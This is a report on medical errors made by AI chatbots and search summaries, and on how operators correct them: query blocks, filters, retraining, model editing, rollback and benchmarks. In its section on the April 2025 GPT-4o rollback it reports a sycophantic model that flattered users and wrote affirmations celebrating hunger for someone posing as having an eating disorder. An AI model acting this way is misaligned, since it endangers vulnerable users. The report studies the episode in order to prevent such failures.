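Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded after using a chatbot, whereas all the studies above evaluated the chatbot's text. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from caring for themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use any source they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

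The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means that somewhat under half of the control group did so. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, while people did so about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot.

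Some correct answers were lost during the conversations, where the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. One reason was that people didn't know what to tell the model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message lacked important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later.

In at least as many cases, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user still didn't give a correct answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better at picking the right suggestion than if they had chosen at random.

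The two people with the brain hemorrhage illustrate the first problem. According to Riddle, only the one the chatbot sent to the emergency room had written "the worst headache I've ever had". Rest in a dark room is reasonable advice for a migraine. A checker who read only that reply would see nothing wrong with it, and one who read the whole conversation might not either, because neither the person nor the chatbot had mentioned the crucial detail. Wu and colleagues found a related weakness in much newer models. Every model did worse when the researchers changed details of a case that shouldn't have affected the advice.

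The trial took place between August and October 2024, and OpenAI told Riddle that it had since fixed some of the problems in ChatGPT, which is plausible because newer models have more medical knowledge. But the models in the trial could already name the right condition 95% of the time, so better medical knowledge alone would not have helped these users much. Asking good questions would have helped more. The participants were also imagining an illness they had read about, whereas real patients know their own symptoms better but may be frightened or in pain.

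Operators can't easily find these errors with automated tests. When Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with an AI model playing each patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients' results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

### Chatbots compared with doctors, web searches and no advice

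Counting only errors makes chatbots look worse than they are, because the people who use them might otherwise get no advice or bad advice. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 of their 100 cases, more than following the advice of any model they tested. An operator that responded to errors by refusing to answer such questions could therefore make things worse for anyone with no doctor to ask.

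In a randomized experiment from the same study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They did better when they had access to GPT-5.4, or could use any tool they liked, than when they worked without AI. But they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions GPT-5.4 had given them. Bean's participants had the same trouble, so medical training evidently doesn't prevent it.

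Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that he encourages patients to use these tools because the advice is "substantially better than nothing". In Bean's trial, however, people with chatbots were worse at naming conditions than people who mostly searched the web, and no better at deciding what to do. That result may not hold for current chatbots, many of which search the web themselves.

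More recent studies of patients are encouraging. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. It gathers details about the patient's situation, explains what to expect and helps come up with questions for the doctor. In the Google Health app, 802 American adults had 866 conversations with either this chatbot or a plain one built on the same model. Patients rated the specialized chatbot higher, as did clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading. The clinicians judged both medically safe. Google was testing its own product, and preparing for an appointment is less risky than deciding whether to go to one. Still, the result suggests that chatbots can be made to ask for missing facts.

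The newest models also seem to make fewer dangerous mistakes on simple subjects. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found that eight of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none was potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the eight, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. The study covered only 11 answers per chatbot on one injury, so it is too small to show much about rare errors.

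### Ten errors against YouTube's rules

The table treats ten errors from these studies as if someone had said the same thing in a YouTube video. It compares each one with YouTube's published examples and its general standard, which covers claims that conflict with local health guidance and pose a serious risk of egregious harm.

| What the chatbot did | Kind of error | Would YouTube's medical rules catch it? |
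|---|---|---|
| Listed herbal medicine, acupuncture and diets as options better than chemotherapy | Known false claim | Probably |
| Said that a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk from the affected breast | Known false claim | Possibly |
| Described bixonimania as a real disease | Invented fact | No |
| Cited journal articles on rosacea that don't exist | Invented fact | No |
| Suggested water for a constipated baby | Contextual error | Possibly |
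| Recommended potassium-rich food for high blood pressure | Contextual error | No |
| Advised a cautious return to a cancer drug after a severe reaction | Contextual error | No |
| Didn't mention the emergency room for an actively suicidal child | Omission | No |
| Didn't send a patient with a diabetic emergency to hospital | Omission | No |
| Suggested rest in a dark room for a headache that was a brain hemorrhage | Error in the exchange | No |

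The chemotherapy answer is the clearest match for YouTube's rules. The platform's framework covers videos that encourage unproven remedies "in place of seeking medical attention", as Medical Dialogues reported in 2023, and its cancer rules name several such claims. A reviewer might still hesitate if the speaker had begun with a warning.

The outcome for two others would depend on the reviewer. None of YouTube's published examples deals with herpes and breast milk, but the physician who rated that answer for Draelos and colleagues noted that herpes is often fatal in infants, so the claim could well meet the general standard. Water can kill babies under six months, though older babies can drink it. A reviewer might remove a video that recommended water for babies in general, or might decide that the speaker meant older ones.

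The other seven would stay up. The claims about bixonimania contradict no official guidance, because no health authority had written any about a disease that didn't exist. The advice about potassium matches what doctors tell most people with high blood pressure. In the cases of the suicidal child and the diabetic emergency, the chatbot left out a necessary sentence, and YouTube's policy on what videos may contain doesn't list anything they must include.

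The ten errors are illustrative and deliberately cover all five kinds, so the proportion that YouTube would catch does not measure how common each kind is. YouTube's reviewers might also decide the doubtful cases differently.

An operator could write a better list than YouTube's for its own chatbot. Draelos and colleagues found that several chatbots recommended water for infants in reply to several different questions. A rule against suggesting water for babies under six months would prevent this recurring and possibly fatal mistake. The chemotherapy entry is also worth having, because a patient who gives up effective treatment may die.

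But banning claims works for only some errors. A ban on recommending potassium would protect people with kidney disease but deprive most people with high blood pressure of good advice. To serve both groups, the chatbot has to ask about kidney disease first or include a warning. It should also ask a child's age before giving advice about fluids, and ask how suddenly a headache began before suggesting rest. These rules about what to ask and include are more like an emergency-line nurse's checklist than YouTube's list of banned claims. Since omissions account for most of the severe errors in the best study available, an operator would prevent more harm with such a checklist than with a longer list of banned claims.

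## What happened when Google withdrew AI health answers?

Rules against false statements miss most of the serious errors that chatbots make, but an operator can take the cruder step of stopping its AI from answering a particular question. Google did this in January 2026 with two questions about liver tests, after a newspaper reported that the answers could mislead patients. This withdrawal is the closest known equivalent of a takedown for generated answers.

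The withdrawn answers were AI Overviews, summaries that Google's Gemini model writes and that appear above the ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users and notes that many may not realize that AI wrote the summaries.

### Two questions about the liver

Doctors had complained about Google's AI Overviews before. In November 2025, BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) criticized one that mixed unproven dental remedies with sound advice on brushing. The Guardian then investigated health Overviews more widely, and OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) dates the resulting incident to January 2.

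On January 11 the newspaper reported that Google had stopped showing Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Two days later those searches returned short excerpts from ordinary web pages instead, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

Liver function tests are blood tests that measure several enzymes and proteins. The normal range for each result depends partly on the laboratory's method, so a patient's report usually prints the range beside the result. The Overviews gave what the Guardian called "masses of numbers, little context" and did not account for sex, age, ethnicity or nationality. Medication and existing illness also matter, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*.

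Suppose a woman's result for one liver enzyme is 45, and her laboratory's upper limit for women is 35. If an Overview gives a single upper limit of 55 for everyone, she may conclude that she is well and skip her follow-up appointment. (These numbers are illustrative.) Even the correct range could mislead her, because people with serious liver disease sometimes have normal results. According to eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026), the Overviews didn't warn of this, and they put the numbers in bold.

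Google left other criticized Overviews up. The Guardian had found one that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. Specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). These patients often struggle to digest food and keep their weight up, so they need the calories. The advice to avoid fat was probably still appearing after the withdrawal, because eWeek describes cancer information that remained up as "really dangerous", the same phrase experts had used for that advice.

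Google told the Guardian that it had kept the Overviews on cancer and mental health because they linked to well-known, reputable sources. It would not discuss individual removals. A spokesperson said that Google's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that good websites supported it. The company said it works on broad improvements where Overviews "miss some context".

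This reply is partly fair about the liver answers, because each range may well have been correct for somebody. The errors were contextual, and a reviewer who checked only whether the numbers were true and well sourced would have passed them. The advice on fat is harder to defend because its readers have all asked about pancreatic cancer, and it is wrong for nearly all of them. Google apparently kept that advice, which contradicted standard care, even though it withdrew a liver answer that was only incomplete.

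### Blocking a question instead of a text

When someone searches, Google's software decides whether to show an Overview, and Gemini writes one from pages that the search system retrieves, so there was no stored article about liver test ranges for Google to delete. In January, Google appears to have used a query block, a rule that stops an AI answer from appearing for particular questions or wordings.

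Google's removal at first missed other wordings of the same searches. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, noted that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still brought up the same kind of summary, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that the technology site TechCrunch tried the variations a few hours after the Guardian's story and got no Overviews. Google may have added those phrases to the block or extended it to the whole topic.

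After Google removed AI Overviews from some medical searches, people could still put the same question to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, on the same page, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*.

Google doesn't publish its rules for when Overviews appear, so outsiders must infer them. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Slightly rewording a search can therefore add or remove an Overview even when Google hasn't blocked anything.

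Google can also hide an answer after Gemini has written it. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care run in April 2025. The researchers saw 1,272 Overviews and found another 157 in the pages' code that Google had generated but not displayed. The hidden ones were less relevant to the question and often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccine material. This looks more like an output filter, which checks the answer, than a block on the question, though the researchers couldn't see Google's reasons.

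### How much a query block prevents

The benefit of a query block depends on how many of the searches on a topic use the blocked wordings. Suppose people make 10,000 searches about liver ranges, every search produces an Overview, and 20% of the Overviews are wrong. Without a block, 2,000 people get a wrong answer. If the blocked wordings cover 30% of the searches, 7,000 Overviews still appear, and 20% of those is 1,400. In general,

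wrong answers left = N × (1 − c) × e

where N is the number of searches, c is the share that the block covers and e is the error rate.

The block has prevented 600 wrong answers but also withheld 2,400 correct ones. It does not change the error rate of the remaining Overviews. If 1,000 of the 3,000 people who see no Overview rephrase the question and get one, 200 of them will be misled, and the total number of people misled will rise to 1,600.

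The formula assumes that errors are equally common in answers to every wording. A block that targeted the wordings with the highest error rates would prevent more errors than the formula predicts. If half the answers to the blocked wordings were wrong, the block would prevent 1,500 of the 2,000 errors and withhold 1,500 correct answers. To target a block this way, an operator has to know which wordings tend to produce wrong answers, and the Guardian could test only a few.

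Removing a video has a similar limit, since it ends later views of only that copy. But someone has to deliberately upload another copy, whereas people can get around a query block by accident when they word the question differently. One advantage of the block over a takedown is that it stops answers Gemini has not yet written, whatever they would have said, so the operator doesn't need a fingerprint of the text.

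### Glue, rocks and Google's earlier fixes

Google had faced a similar embarrassment in May 2024, soon after it launched Overviews across the United States. One overview recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza, and another suggested eating a small rock every day. In *AI Overviews*, Google explained that the advice about rocks came from a satirical article republished by a geological software provider. Hardly anyone had asked about eating rocks before, so there was little else for the system to find.

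Google wrote at the time that "we don't simply 'fix' queries one by one". It made more than a dozen changes meant to improve whole groups of searches, including ones it had not seen yet. Its software got better at detecting nonsensical questions and drew less on satire and posts by ordinary users. Google also restricted AI Overviews for searches where they weren't helping, and made further "triggering refinements" for health without describing them.

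Fixes of this kind affect many more searches than blocking a single query does. Once the software ignores a satirical article, the article can't mislead anyone, however they word the question. But the liver answers didn't come from satire. If Google was right that good websites supported them, there was no bad page to exclude, because the error arose when Gemini took ranges from those pages and left out the qualifications. That may be why Google used in January the piecemeal method it had disavowed in 2024, though it has never said so.

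Google also reported in 2024 that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Those policies cover harmful and obscene material. An incomplete normal range for a liver test probably wouldn't violate them, so the low rate is weak evidence of medical accuracy.

### Health Overviews later in 2026

Google continued to show AI Overviews for health questions after January. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google between September 16 and 18, and Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians wrote criteria for what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the Overviews against those criteria. In a check on 3,000 graded examples, it agreed with physicians slightly more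 closely than they agreed with one another.

The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, which fits the earlier finding that chatbots' most serious errors are mostly omissions. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one. One such claim was that a patient should have blood levels checked every two weeks while taking a drug that can become toxic within days.

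These figures probably make ordinary health searches look worse than they are. HealthBench's questions are long, with a median of 31 words, and its criteria suit longer answers than Overviews usually give. In Xu and colleagues' sample of trending searches, only 26.6% of the 278 health searches produced an Overview. The Overviews in the September audit handled emergencies well, advising care with the right urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

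The September audit also undermines Google's reason for keeping the cancer Overviews. After correcting for errors in their software, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. One Overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its sources recommended. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. A link to a reputable website is therefore weak evidence that the advice beside it is right.

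None of this shows whether Google improved its health answers after January, because Agnoli and colleagues tested them only once and no earlier audit used the same questions. But their results show that blocking a list of wordings could achieve little. About 460 Overviews made a claim that physicians had warned against, each in answer to a different question that people could word in many ways.

The researchers urge Google to switch Overviews off for complex or risky questions, or to have them refer people to a doctor. Blocking a whole category of questions would cover far more wordings than blocking specific phrases. But switching Overviews off would also remove the correct advice to seek emergency care, so referring people to a doctor is the better proposal.

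### Who noticed, who was told and what was lost

Journalists, health charities and outside experts identified the liver error. They could do so because anyone can type the same words into Google and get roughly the same answer as other people. But screenshots of Overviews are poor evidence. In 2024 Google said that people had faked many of them, including some about smoking in pregnancy. It advised anyone who saw a screenshot to run the search themselves, but a search can confirm a screenshot only while Google still shows the answer.

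Google blocked the liver Overviews within about nine days of the Guardian's first report, which is quick, but they could have been misleading people for months before that. Nobody outside Google knows how long they had been up or how many people read them, because unlike a removed YouTube video, they had no upload date or view count that someone might have archived.

Press reports don't mention any message to people who had already seen the answers. Those who searched again found ordinary excerpts in place of the summary, and nothing indicated that the earlier answer had been unsafe. A patient who had already decided that her test result was normal had no reason to search again.

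Searchers probably lost little when Google withdrew the answers. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Google says its user feedback shows higher satisfaction, but it published no figures with that claim.

However, the web page excerpts that Google featured at the top of its results in place of Overviews were not clearly safer. Hu and colleagues found that only 7% of such excerpts advised seeing a health professional, compared with 11% of Overviews. When an excerpt and an Overview appeared together, they contradicted each other about a third of the time. An excerpt can also give the normal range for a liver test without its context, although it comes from a single page that the reader can open.

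### Why this is harder in a chat

A search page still works without its AI Overview. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025) describes interviews in which no participant reported stopping at the summary, and some skipped it. People may be more diligent when a researcher is watching, but the other results are still available to them. If a chatbot's operator blocks a question, the user gets a refusal and no list of websites to consult instead.

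Wordings are also much harder to block in a chat. A woman might paste in her blood test results, mention her medication two messages later and then ask "so is that okay?" A rule about "liver function tests" would miss her last message, and blocking the words she used there would also block thousands of harmless conversations, so the software would have to interpret the whole exchange.

Outsiders can't repeat a chatbot conversation the way the Guardian repeated its searches. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation and never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him, so nobody could have told OpenAI what wording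 to block.

However, a chatbot can ask the woman what range her laboratory printed beside the result, while the liver Overviews gave ranges without any information about the patient. If the chatbot's operator blocked the topic, she would lose the chance of a better answer than any Overview could have given her.

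## What can an operator change after a wrong answer?

Draelos and colleagues found that several chatbots recommended giving water to infants, which can kill a baby under six months old. If an operator learns that its chatbot gives this advice to parents of constipated babies, it needs to improve the chatbot's answer. Deleting the past replies would protect almost nobody, and blocking questions about baby constipation would leave the next parent with no answer.

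An operator can try to correct a wrong answer in seven ways. It can add an output filter, change the chatbot's standing instructions or change the sources the chatbot retrieves, all without changing the language model itself. It can alter the model through further training or by editing a stored fact. It can also replace the model with an earlier version (a rollback) or withdraw it altogether.

### Filters, instructions and sources

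An output filter is a separate check on a generated answer that can stop or alter it before the user sees it. Here it might look for replies that mention both a baby and drinking water, and have the model rewrite them. An operator can probably add such a rule within hours. Unlike a query block, the rule works however the parent words the question. But a crude filter would also stop a reply that says never to give a young baby water, because it contains the same words. It would also miss a reply whose only fault is that it doesn't ask the baby's age.

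Word filters have caused this kind of trouble before. The image generator Midjourney tried to prevent sexualized pictures by refusing prompts containing terms for the human reproductive system, including "cervix" (Gahntz, 2023, *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*). A chatbot with the same filter couldn't discuss cervical cancer. Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago read more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in AI tools. Users said the tools blocked plainly malicious requests well, but also blocked innocent ones and sometimes treated identical requests differently. People who post about a filter are often annoyed with it, so we can't use the posts to estimate how common these mistakes are.

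Standing instructions are text the operator's software places before every conversation. The operator could add a line telling the model to ask a child's age before giving advice about fluids. The change takes effect as soon as the operator deploys it, and it covers wordings nobody anticipated, because the model applies the instruction to whatever a parent writes. It can also address an omission, which a simple filter can't. However, models don't follow instructions perfectly. When Omar and colleagues added a one-line warning about inaccurate information, about half the errors remained. Standing instructions also accompany conversations about tax returns and poetry, and if the operator kept adding a line for every medical hazard, the lines would start to interfere with one another.

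If the chatbot searches the web, the operator can exclude a bad page or prioritize a good one, such as a children's hospital's advice on feeding. This too is quick, and it doesn't damage what the model already knows. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it works with cancer trial results. When the models were given the right evidence directly, their scores rose by 20 to 50 percentage points on every kind of question. When a keyword search had to find the evidence, the gain was 11 points on the simplest question and roughly zero on the others. The search put the right document in its top three results only about 40% of the time, and the models often made poor use of what it did find. These were small models with a basic search tool, so a commercial chatbot should do better. But an operator that adds a good page still has to check that the chatbot finds and uses it.

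### Further training

Further training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word it is likely to write next. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses, rates them on measures such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

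For the constipated baby, the training examples would include replies that ask the child's age. With enough varied examples, the model may learn to ask for missing facts in general, which would help with many other questions. That makes further training the most promising remedy for omissions, the largest group of serious errors, but it is slow. OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year.

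OpenAI reports large gains from its recent work on health. Automated monitors that check real ChatGPT conversations flagged 71% fewer health responses for a possible factual error over two months, according to Search Engine Journal. In a comparison OpenAI ran, physicians rated answers by its GPT-5.5 Instant model higher than answers written by other physicians. Without the starting rate, we can't tell how many errors remain after the 71% drop. The monitors may also miss errors that a physician would catch.

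Training can also make some answers worse while it improves the average. The developers of *Cura 1T* (2026), a healthcare model, trained it to stop leaving out points that doctors expected. Its score on a test of replies to clinicians rose from 50% to 60%, but a subset of its answers got worse by 25 points. An operator that looked only at the average would have kept this version. The developers undid the training, removed boilerplate text from their examples and retrained the model for a shorter period, which raised the score to 63%.

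### Editing a single fact

Retraining a model to correct one fact seems wasteful, so researchers have looked for ways to change the fact directly. Suppose a model has learned to associate young babies with drinking water. Some layers of a language model work a little like a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject, here "a baby under six months", enters the layer, which multiplies it by a grid of weights. Another list comes out, carrying what the model associates with that subject. If *k* is the list that goes in, *W* the grid and *v* the list that comes out, then

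*W* × *k* = *v*

The editor calculates a different output, *v*′, that would lead the model to write that such a baby should not drink water. It then looks for a new grid, *W*′, that satisfies *W*′ × *k* = *v*′ and changes the output for other subjects as little as possible. The calculation is quick and doesn't need a large set of examples.

The early methods of this kind were ROME, which appeared in 2022 and rewrote one fact at a time, and MEMIT, which followed soon afterward and could insert many at once. Researchers reported success rates above 90% on general facts, but medicine proved harder. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) used six methods to insert the right answers to medical exam questions that three small models had got wrong. Most methods corrected fewer than half of the answers.

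Even a successful edit could have side effects. On one set of questions, a newer method, AlphaEdit, corrected 44% of the answers in one of Meta's Llama models. The edited model got only 31% right when the same fact came up in a new clinical case. It also got 13% of unrelated questions wrong after answering them correctly before the edit.

Repeated edits did more harm. After 100 edits with MEMIT, two Llama models scored zero on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, and some of their output was random punctuation. AlphaEdit did much less damage. The larger Llama model's arithmetic score fell only from 77.9% to 76.5%, but its accuracy on a separate set of medical questions dropped by 9.5%. Chen and colleagues got better results by inserting an explanation with each answer, but the average improvement was at most 11%.

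Thede and colleagues tested whether a model that can repeat a corrected fact can also use it. They fed five small models 283 trial results in weekly batches, for example that treatment A works less well than treatment B for a certain cancer. They then asked about each result in five ways: the question used for the update, a rewording of that question, a version with the two treatments in reverse order, an open question comparing the treatments, and a request for treatment advice that didn't mention the comparison.

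The table shows the change in score in percentage points. MEMOIR, the editing method that did best on the original question, stores corrections in an added memory.

| Method | Original question | Reworded | Reversed | Open comparison | Treatment advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| Further training (average) | +49 | +36 | +19 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Keyword search | +11 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

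After an edit like this, a chatbot might correctly say that a four-month-old shouldn't drink water, but still suggest water to a parent who asks how to relieve their four-month-old's constipation. Parents are much more likely to ask about constipation.

Another method, GRACE, gained 46 points on the original question but only half a point on the reworded one, probably because it looks up a correction only when a question closely matches the original. YouTube's fingerprints have a similar weakness, since they match only copies of a recording.

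Corrections also weakened as more were added. MEMOIR's gain on earlier facts shrank by 32 points, and the gain from further training shrank by 20 to 30. Further training also reduced the models' general abilities by about 4% to 6%. MEMIT and AlphaEdit did much more damage, and AlphaEdit even made the models worse on the questions it was supposed to correct. Chen and colleagues found AlphaEdit fairly stable, but they stopped at 100 edits, while Thede and colleagues made 283.

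Both studies used models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and the larger models may respond better to corrections. There is still little evidence that an operator could safely use this method to correct many medical facts one after another.

### The rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a model update and published an unusually full account of the rollback. The problem was that the model's answers were too flattering, not that they contained a false medical fact.

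On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and by Friday every user had it. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It agreed with users and praised them too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". That reply was dangerous to health, but a list of banned claims would not cover it, because the line makes no factual claim about medicine.

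OpenAI monitored use of the update and read feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, including two days for the remedy.

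OpenAI concluded that several changes had combined to cause the fault, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, so this signal favored agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem before release, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery that could delay a launch, even though its published rules for the model already discouraged flattery. It released the update because the small group of users who tried it responded well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for a company to release a model whose goals so clearly differed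 from the ones the company had set.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It added tests for flattery and committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems, including false statements, even when the only evidence is its testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish each update's known limitations.

The rollback worked because the earlier version didn't have the fault. An operator can't count on that with a medical error. Draelos and colleagues found the advice about water in several companies' chatbots. This suggests that the models learned it from widely available text, in which case an earlier version would probably give the same advice. A rollback also discards whatever the update improved. OpenAI's update, for instance, was meant to include fresher data. If such data contains new medical guidance,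 returning to the old model brings back the outdated advice.

### Withdrawing a model

An operator can quickly and reliably stop all of a model's wrong answers by withdrawing it, but this also stops all its correct ones. That may not be safe, because in the cases that Wu and colleagues studied, doing nothing could have caused severe harm more often than following any model's advice. An operator with several models can reduce the loss by switching users to another that doesn't make the same mistake.

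Companies that host models for others to download can remove a model file much as YouTube removes a video. In June 2022 a developer uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the far-right section of an online forum, to the hosting site Hugging Face. After complaints that it would produce hate speech, Hugging Face blocked the download but left the documentation and discussion online, as Gahntz recounts. As with videos, copies that people have already downloaded continue to work after a removal. People harmed by a model may also ask a court to order its withdrawal.

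### Turning an error into a lasting test

After the operator has corrected the advice about water, a later update could bring the error back. To catch this, the operator can write several conversations in which a parent asks about a constipated baby, list what a good reply should contain and avoid, and test every new version on them before release.

OpenAI's HealthBench, which Agnoli and colleagues used to grade AI Overviews, applies this method on a large scale. To build it, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, each of the doctors' criteria has a value between −10 and 10. The score for a conversation is

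score = points earned ÷ total of all positive points

Suppose the criteria for the baby have these invented values: +7 for asking the child's age, +5 for listing signs that call for a doctor, and −9 for recommending water without knowing the age. A reply that lists the signs but recommends water scores (5 − 9) ÷ 12, or −33%. A reply that lists the signs but never mentions water or age scores 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. This second reply would pass a check against a list of banned claims, but under HealthBench it misses the 7 points for asking the child's age.

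Scores on HealthBench have risen quickly. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32% in 2025 and the company's newer o3 model scored 60%. By November 2026 leading models scored so similarly that *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that ranks medical AI, replaced the test with a successor, HealthBench Professional, which consists of 525 conversations in which a clinician asks for help. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% on the new test, Claude Fable 5 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 56.6%, according to the software company Vellum.

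HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, because a long reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applied this adjustment to HealthBench Hard, a more difficult selection of the original HealthBench conversations. The report's own model had outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but fell behind both after the adjustment. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 1,700.

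The newest model isn't always the best on a given subject. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Fable 5 on HealthBench Professional. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which uses only the mental health conversations from HealthBench, found a similar decline from Claude Opus 5 (62.0%) to Claude Fable 5 (59.1%). An operator that stopped running old tests once its model had passed them would miss such declines.

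Average scores also hide weaknesses. Among the ten models that *InclusionMed* ranked highest, scores for safety and ethics on HealthBench Professional ranged from 21% to 62.5%. The project found no suitable test of how well models help patients and the public, so its rankings are weak evidence of how useful a model would be to, say, a worried parent. Only 79 of the 388 tests it considered involved more than one round of conversation, yet many of the failures Bean and colleagues observed happened because users left out a crucial fact and the chatbot didn't ask for it.

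### Reports from users, and fewer warnings

An operator can write a test for an error only after learning of it, and its users are the people who see the answers. In EU DisinfoLab's *Terms of (dis)service* (2025), Sessa compared the published policies of 11 chatbots on misinformation, including how users can report it. Some didn't mention misinformation, and those that did rarely defined it. The companies paid more attention to reports of security flaws than to reports of bad content. They gave few details about who reviews reports or how quickly, and most said that checking facts was the user's responsibility. The companies may do more in practice than their policies promise. Gao and colleagues found much the same in the policies of 14 AI tools, few of which explained how to report a problem or appeal a decision.

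Better reporting forms would not catch errors that users don't recognize. A parent who doesn't know that water is dangerous for a young baby has no reason to press thumbs-down, and may press thumbs-up because the reply was clear and reassuring. The GPT-4o episode showed the risk of training on such ratings. Reports are more useful if someone with medical knowledge reviews them before they affect the model. OpenAI says that it has physicians review sample responses, describe what a good one would be and identify how responses fail. This can uncover errors that no user would report.

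O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* describes research that found such warnings disappearing, and EU DisinfoLab notes that OpenAI removed some content warnings from ChatGPT. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human interaction with AI at MIT, told O'Donnell that people generally trust these tools too much on health. He thinks dropping the warnings makes people less worried about false advice and so increases use.

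A general warning doesn't correct a wrong answer, and people may stop noticing one that appears under every reply. Still, it might prompt a parent to call a pediatrician before acting on the advice. As warnings become rarer, the accuracy of the answer matters more.

### Where moderation experience helps

Gahntz argues that AI companies can learn from content moderation even though social media platforms never solved it. He wants them to document their rules and enforcement, and suggests they consider publishing how often they reject prompts and how often users report answers. YouTube's history offers more specific lessons, such as naming the health authority behind a rule and saying openly when that authority has changed its position.

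When an operator improves its model or its standing instructions, the improvement applies to everyone who asks from then on, including people whose wording nobody foresaw. This is an advantage over YouTube, which had to find and remove each copy of the film *Plandemic* separately.

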